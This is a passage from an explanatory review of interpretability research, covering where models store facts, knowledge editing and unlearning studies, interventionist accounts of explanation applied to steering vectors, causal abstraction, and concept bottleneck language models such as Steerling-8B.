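The selected heads kept a slight advantage when the test compared the probabilities of fixed answers instead of scoring generated text. Wang and Veitch acknowledge that these heads may be special for what the model "knows", but not for what it writes. Their experiment covers only one behaviour in one model, and the trained edits are more flexible than a fixed steering vector. Still, the experiment raises the same problem for locations that the 800 code-writing vectors raised for directions.

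### Editing the step that looks up the fact

If an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere, the old fact may remain in the model after the model's answer has changed. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this in *Mechanistic Unlearning* and argued that a different kind of localization can prevent it. Causal tracing ranks components by their effect on the output, whereas Guo and colleagues looked for the feed-forward blocks that first add the fact to the subject's activation.

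For facts about which sport an athlete plays, the researchers trained probes at each layer and chose to edit the layers where probe accuracy rose sharply. CounterFact, a set of facts that Meng and colleagues compiled, has too many possible answers for such a probe. For that dataset, the researchers used patching to find the components that turn a stored fact into an answer, and then the feed-forward blocks that supply those components.

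They fine-tuned only the chosen blocks in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, assigning a wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes. On multiple-choice questions about the athletes, these models gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited at other locations.

The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered about 20 percent of the forgotten information after lookup edits and as much as 63 percent after edits guided by causal tracing. In models edited by output-based methods such as tracing, probes on early layers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly, as the override hypothesis predicts. Lookup edits did better on the probe test partly because the researchers had used similar probes to choose where to edit, but the multiple-choice and relearning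 tests don't have this problem.

The advantage did not hold when the researchers edited the model to associate every player of one sport with golf, as most locations then did about equally well. The researchers could compare relearning on only one task, because on the others it was too easy or too hard regardless of location.

Like Hase and colleagues, Guo and colleagues consider causal tracing a poor guide to editing. They often found that edits guided by it worked no better than updating the whole model. The two groups disagree about whether this applies to localization in general. Editing any of many layers can change the answer to a prompt, but editing the lookup layers worked better when the change also had to survive a new question format or retraining.

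*ManiEdit* (2026) reports gains on a different measure, how closely a model's answers match the desired text after successive edits to knowledge expressed as free text. Adding its Pivot Localization step to an existing editor improved the match in all six combinations of model and test. In one combination, the overlap score rose from 16.1 to 28.9. Removing the step from ManiEdit's own method lowered its score by 3.8 points on average. These comparisons show that the step helps, but not whether it works better than choosing locations at random.

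### When researchers choose where knowledge is stored

In an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain which weights store a fact, so an edit might fail only because it targeted the wrong weights. In two studies of *unlearning*, the removal of knowledge from a trained model, researchers avoided this problem by choosing in advance which weights would learn that knowledge.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found that knowing where a model had learned facts gave no measurable advantage in making it forget them. Using questions and answers about fictitious authors, they first taught two models the facts to be kept, updating all the weights. They then taught the models the facts to be forgotten, updating only a random 10 percent of the vectors that feed-forward blocks use to write their output. They applied four unlearning methods, either to those vectors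 or to a different random 10 percent. The trade-off between forgetting and retention was about the same for both regions, with every p-value above 0.3.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented personal details about six groups of people. Training on each group's details could update only that group's own random 5 percent of the eligible weights. The models were to forget the details of three groups and retain those of the other three.

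Boglioni and colleagues measured how well each unlearning method's changes picked out the weights that stored the forgotten details, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515 in the 1-billion-parameter model. Yet it removed email addresses almost as well as a method given the correct weights, which scored 0.915. The difference was clearer after the researchers retrained the models on other people's details and asked each question up to 200 times, when the method given the correct weights leaked the fewest email addresses. For phone and driver's licence numbers, though, SimNPO resisted this attack equally well.

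Differences between the studies could explain their conclusions. Lee, Hwang and colleagues used the same unlearning methods in both regions. In LACUNA, the informed method differed from SimNPO in its algorithm as well as in where it edited, so location may not account for the whole difference in results. LACUNA also stored the retained people's details in separate weights, so by design an edit confined to the right weights largely spared them. In the earlier study, both regions had already been trained on the facts to be kept, so editing only one region didn't protect those facts in the same way.

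*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes another reason why results conflict. It argues that localization helps with factual knowledge because the feed-forward circuits involved stay in place during further training, but doesn't help with skills that depend on attention because their circuits move. This can't explain the result from Lee, Hwang and colleagues, who found that localization gave no advantage for factual knowledge in feed-forward blocks. It also doesn't rule out switching off attention heads directly, which involves no further training. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this can remove particular capabilities.

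How separately a model stores different pieces of knowledge may matter more. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and algorithms fixed. With all three algorithms tested, models whose representations overlapped less forgot the target knowledge with less damage to the rest. Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary models may not store memories in one place, and suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training so that people know where to edit later.

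## When successful control counts as an explanation

A researcher can change a model's answer without finding where the model retrieved it. But under one influential theory of explanation, being able to change an outcome seems to be enough to explain it.

James Woodward set out interventionism, a theory of causal explanation, in 2003. In its basic form, described in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016), causal information explains an outcome because it shows what would have happened if things had been different. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of a plant whose height depends on water and fertiliser. If we know that an extra litre of water a week would have made the plant two centimetres taller, we know part of the reason for its height. The relation between water and height need not be a law of nature, and it may not hold if the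 pot floods.

Applied to steering, the argument runs as follows:

1. To explain an outcome is to say what would change it.
2. Adding a certain vector to the activations would change the model's output.
3. Therefore, the vector explains the output.

There is also an argument from explanation to control. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) holds that explanatory relations are those that in principle support interventions, so whatever explains an output should also offer a way to control it. If both arguments work, explanation and control coincide. But relations need only support interventions in principle, so an attempt at steering can fail even when the explanation identifies the right variable.

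### A switch that bypasses the thermostat

The first argument has a bigger problem. Imagine a thermostat that turns on a boiler when the room falls below 19 degrees. An electrician adds a switch that turns on the boiler whatever the thermostat reads, checks that it works every time, and leaves it off. One morning the room is at 16 degrees and the boiler comes on. The switch gives perfect control over the boiler, but it doesn't explain why the boiler came on that morning, because nobody touched the switch.

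The switch explains what the boiler does when somebody flips it, and a steering vector likewise explains the output of a steered model. We can't extend this explanation to the unsteered model unless the intervention meets three more conditions.

First, the intervention must change something that the system itself sets during normal operation. The thermostat's reading meets this condition because it follows the room's temperature, but the switch doesn't because it stays where the electrician left it. The third coordinate in the worked linear example also fails, since it was zero for every input, although changing it could raise the output. Steering vectors may fail for the same reason if they put a network in a state that no prompt produces.

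Second, the intervention must work through that variable alone. Holding an ice pack against the thermostat is a good way to test whether its reading controls the boiler. Opening all the windows is a worse test if the boiler has its own frost sensor, because the cold could start the boiler through that sensor instead. In the linear example, adding the probe's weight vector raised the reading of f1 but changed the output only through f2.

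Third, the relation must generalise. Woodward requires explanatory relations to be invariant, meaning they still hold when various other conditions change. If the ice pack turned on the boiler in only one house, we would suspect that the effect depended on that house's wiring.

### Control handles and mediating variables

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, draw a similar distinction in a case study of steering. Suppose that adding αv to the activation h makes a model more likely to refuse requests as α increases. In the notation of causal inference, the probabilities

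p(output | do(h := h + αv))

vary with α, where "do" means that the researcher sets the activation instead of observing it. This result establishes that v is a *control handle*. The claim that the model "has a refusal variable" is stronger. It means that v corresponds to a causal variable that mediates the computation, which is to say that the prompt affects the answer by way of that variable.

A control handle may fall short of this because it combines several concepts, is one of many vectors with the same effect, or exploits a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask for evidence that the vector works on other kinds of input and that its effect is specific to a limited subspace. Ideally, interventions on it would also combine properly with the model's other computations. For example, if v controlled honesty, changing the topic and the honesty of an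 answer together should produce an answer on the new topic that is honest or dishonest as intended.

Patching has a similar limitation. If copying an activation produces a behaviour, the copied information was enough to produce it, but another route could also produce it. Joshi and colleagues therefore endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to test both directions by restoring the activation in a run that lacks the behaviour and disrupting it in a run that has it.

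Joshi and colleagues also distinguish between an intervention's average effect and what would have happened in a particular case, and they regard claims of the second kind as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Such claims are easier to study in neural networks than in patients or economies, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. Joshi and colleagues accept that such a run can show that the change would have caused a refusal on that prompt. Turning this into a claim about a concept is harder, because the researcher must decide what else to hold fixed while the concept changes.

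In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the methods supported. That count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for judging interpretability more pragmatically, by success on test tasks chosen to represent an ultimate goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports wider conclusions only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. This objection is fair for claims about untested inputs, but someone who needs a model to be polite in one product can test it there, and may need only a way to control that behavior. Joshi and colleagues themselves suggest that steering may only require finding the subspace that holds a concept, while editing knowledge requires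 separating its individual elements.

### Finding an algorithm in a network

One can describe an intervention on a network activation containing thousands of numbers in terms of those numbers or in terms of a high-level variable such as "the sum so far". Franklin-Hall argues that early versions of interventionism can show that high-level variables are causally relevant, but not that they ever explain better than low-level ones.

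*Causal abstraction* precisely links the high-level description to the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) sets out a version in which a researcher divides the network's variables into separate groups, one for each variable in a simpler, high-level model, with an optional group for leftovers. A map then translates the state of each group into a value of the corresponding high-level variable. The simpler model is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the result always gives the same answer as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention on the simpler model.

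Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we propose that it first computes S = a + b and then S + c. We run the network on 1, 2 and 3, and separately on 4, 5 and 7. If part of the activation holds S, copying that part from the second run into the first should change the answer from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

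The test's value depends on how freely we may choose the map. Sutter and colleagues argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that causal abstraction becomes vacuous without prior limits on the map. Using non-linear maps, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80 percent in untrained models with random weights.

If every input produces a different activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input from its activation, compute the value of S, and find an activation that produces the required answer. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performs.

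Sutter and colleagues say that flexible maps may find structure that the network does not have, and that requiring the maps to be linear avoids this problem. But this restriction assumes that networks encode information linearly, so it could miss an algorithm that uses a variable in some other form.

More than one algorithm can also pass when the maps are linear. Suppose the activation in the example is the list (a, b, c), which the network adds up in one step. Copying the component along (1, 1, 0) from the second run into the first turns (1, 2, 3) into (4, 5, 3), and the answer is 12, as the algorithm predicts. A rival algorithm that computes b + c first predicts 1 + 12 = 13, and copying the component along (0, 1, 1) instead gives (1, 5.5, 6.5), which adds up to 13. Both algorithms pass for every pair of inputs, although this network computes neither partial sum.

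*Parasite Features* (2026) reports a more worrying failure, in which some linear maps find features that link causally unrelated properties and so behave like the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. More flexible maps made such false pathways more likely. The paper adds that finding a false pathway doesn't rule out the real variable, which the model might represent non-linearly.

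*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) names three safeguards: keeping the groups of network variables separate, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. According to the paper, these reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

The order of a network's layers provides another, more natural constraint. If a network computes a + b first, there should be a later point where changing a or b separately no longer affects the answer but changing their sum still does. The one-step network has no such point. Feucht and colleagues found roughly such a point for sums in Llama. A linear map that also respects this order is a much better explanation than one that only gives the right answers after swaps, although it still depends on choosing the right variables to test.

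### Building the variables in

Another way to avoid an arbitrary map is to fix it before training. A *concept bottleneck model* predicts concepts that people have labelled, then computes its output from them. In the original design of 2020, the output is a weighted sum of the concepts. The concepts are mediating variables by construction, since the input can affect the output only through them.

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, state three conditions for such a design to be interpretable to its users. First, each concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the users. Second, the values of the concepts must fully determine the output. If a model classifies an object as an apple because it is small and round, changing the background should not change the classification. Third, the model must combine the concepts in a way people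 can follow, so a rule with a thousand parts would not qualify.

The largest test of the approach so far may be Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It generates text by filling in masked tokens, in blocks of 64. Between its last layer and its unembedding vectors, a concept module splits the activation h into three parts:

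h = (named concepts) + (unnamed concepts) + (remainder)

The first part is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 concepts with labels. The second is the same kind of sum for about 100,000 concepts that the model learned without labels. The third is the remainder. Since a token's score is the inner product of h with the token's unembedding vector, each concept adds an exact term to the score. For example, if a concept has a weight of 0.5 and its vector's inner product with the unembedding vector is 4, it adds 2 to the score, and setting its weight to zero while holding everything else fixed lowers the score by 2. At this step, reading a concept's contribution and predicting the effect of removing it are the same calculation.

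The three parts would add up to h even if the concept vectors were random, because the remainder is defined as whatever is left, so this exactness means less than it seems to. SAE features and their reconstruction error also add up exactly to the activation. Training gives the concepts their role by rewarding the model for detecting them and randomly dropping parts of the remainder so that the model relies on it less. The three parts also don't show how earlier layers determine which concepts activate, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim to explain every part of the network.

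By the paper's measure, concepts account for 88 percent of each score in the base model. This figure includes the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the output the labels explain. The measure also ignores whether a contribution is positive or negative. Suppose the named concepts added 10 to a score, the unnamed ones subtracted 9 and the remainder added 1. The concepts' share would be 95 percent, although the remainder equals half of the final score of 2.

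### Steering the built-in concepts

The steering that Madsen and colleagues tested adds a concept's vector to the activations at a series of earlier layers. Its effect still has to pass through the non-linear part of the network, so it isn't simply an edit to the exact terms. They sampled 72 concepts and adapted AxBench's scoring, with ratings from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence and for quality. The last column gives the harmonic mean of the two averages.

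| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After main training, prompting | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After main training, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the main training, steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but the text was much worse. About a third of the concepts never became active in the module, however strong the steering. Adding the model's own concept vectors to earlier layers didn't reliably control it, even though it used those vectors to compute its outputs. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the absence of such interventions during training.

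They therefore included steering practice in the further training, rewarding the model for activating a concept when they added its vector and for giving more probability to words typical of that concept. In a shorter experiment, steering scored 1.09 after further training without this practice and 1.19 with it. As with ReFT-r1, though, researchers trained the vector for both reading and control, so we can learn little about ordinary networks from its success.

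Removing a concept exactly can also have off-target effects. A concept's vector lowers the scores of some tokens, so subtracting its whole term raises them. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the whole term for a concept about academic and commercial publishing, they promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They addressed this by subtracting only from the tokens that the concept favours.

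The design also has drawbacks. Removing the remainder would force every output through the concepts, but Madsen and colleagues kept it because the model lost too much ability without it. Steerling-8B therefore doesn't meet the condition that fixing the named concepts determines the output. The base model averaged 51.6 percent on seven standard tests, compared with 57.8 percent for six open models of similar size. The instruction-tuned version averaged 33.6 percent on six tests, compared with 45.4 percent for five comparable models.

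Those models had 2 to 16 times as much training compute, so the gaps don't reflect the effect of the concepts alone. A fairer comparison is between small models trained with and without the concept module. From this comparison, Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module reduces performance only slightly and that the reduction doesn't grow with scale, although they fitted each trend to only four compute budgets. All these results come from the model's developer. Barbiero and colleagues go further and claim that language models built to meet their conditions perform as well as equivalent opaque ones.

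### Whether the labels are right

A concept can add an exact term to every score and still have a misleading label. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The concept's calculated effect would be numerically correct, but a person reading the label would misunderstand the cause. Researchers call this *concept leakage*. It can arise because training to predict text rewards the model for storing any useful information in a concept's weight.

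To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues often replaced the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones during the main training. They phased this out during further training, since labels aren't available when people use the model. That may have allowed leakage to return, and none of their four interpretability measures tests for it directly.

Nine annotators saw words typical of the texts assigned to each of 100 concepts. They judged the words to form a recognisable concept in 55 percent of responses and to be incoherent in 17 percent. In a second round, covering 34 concepts, the automatic labels scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for labels written by other annotators and 2.72 or less for labels of similar but wrong concepts. This is good evidence that the labels describe categories in the training text. But the categories existed before the model did, so the study can't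 show that the model's vectors have the same meaning.

The evidence about the vectors themselves is weaker. A language model compared each label with the tokens that the concept's vector promotes most, and rated the match 3.8 out of 5 on average. The error in detecting concepts was only 0.002, but this is weak evidence of accurate detection because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. If a passage has about eight concepts, as in Madsen and colleagues' test of their labelling system, giving every concept the same small probability would produce an error of about 0.0023.

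Barbiero and colleagues propose a more demanding test of meaning, which checks how a concept's score changes when the input changes. If enlarging an apple in a picture lowers a model's score for "size", the score does not match what users mean by size. To test a "sports" concept, one could add or remove sport from passages while keeping the people's gender the same, which should change the score, and then change only their gender, which should not.
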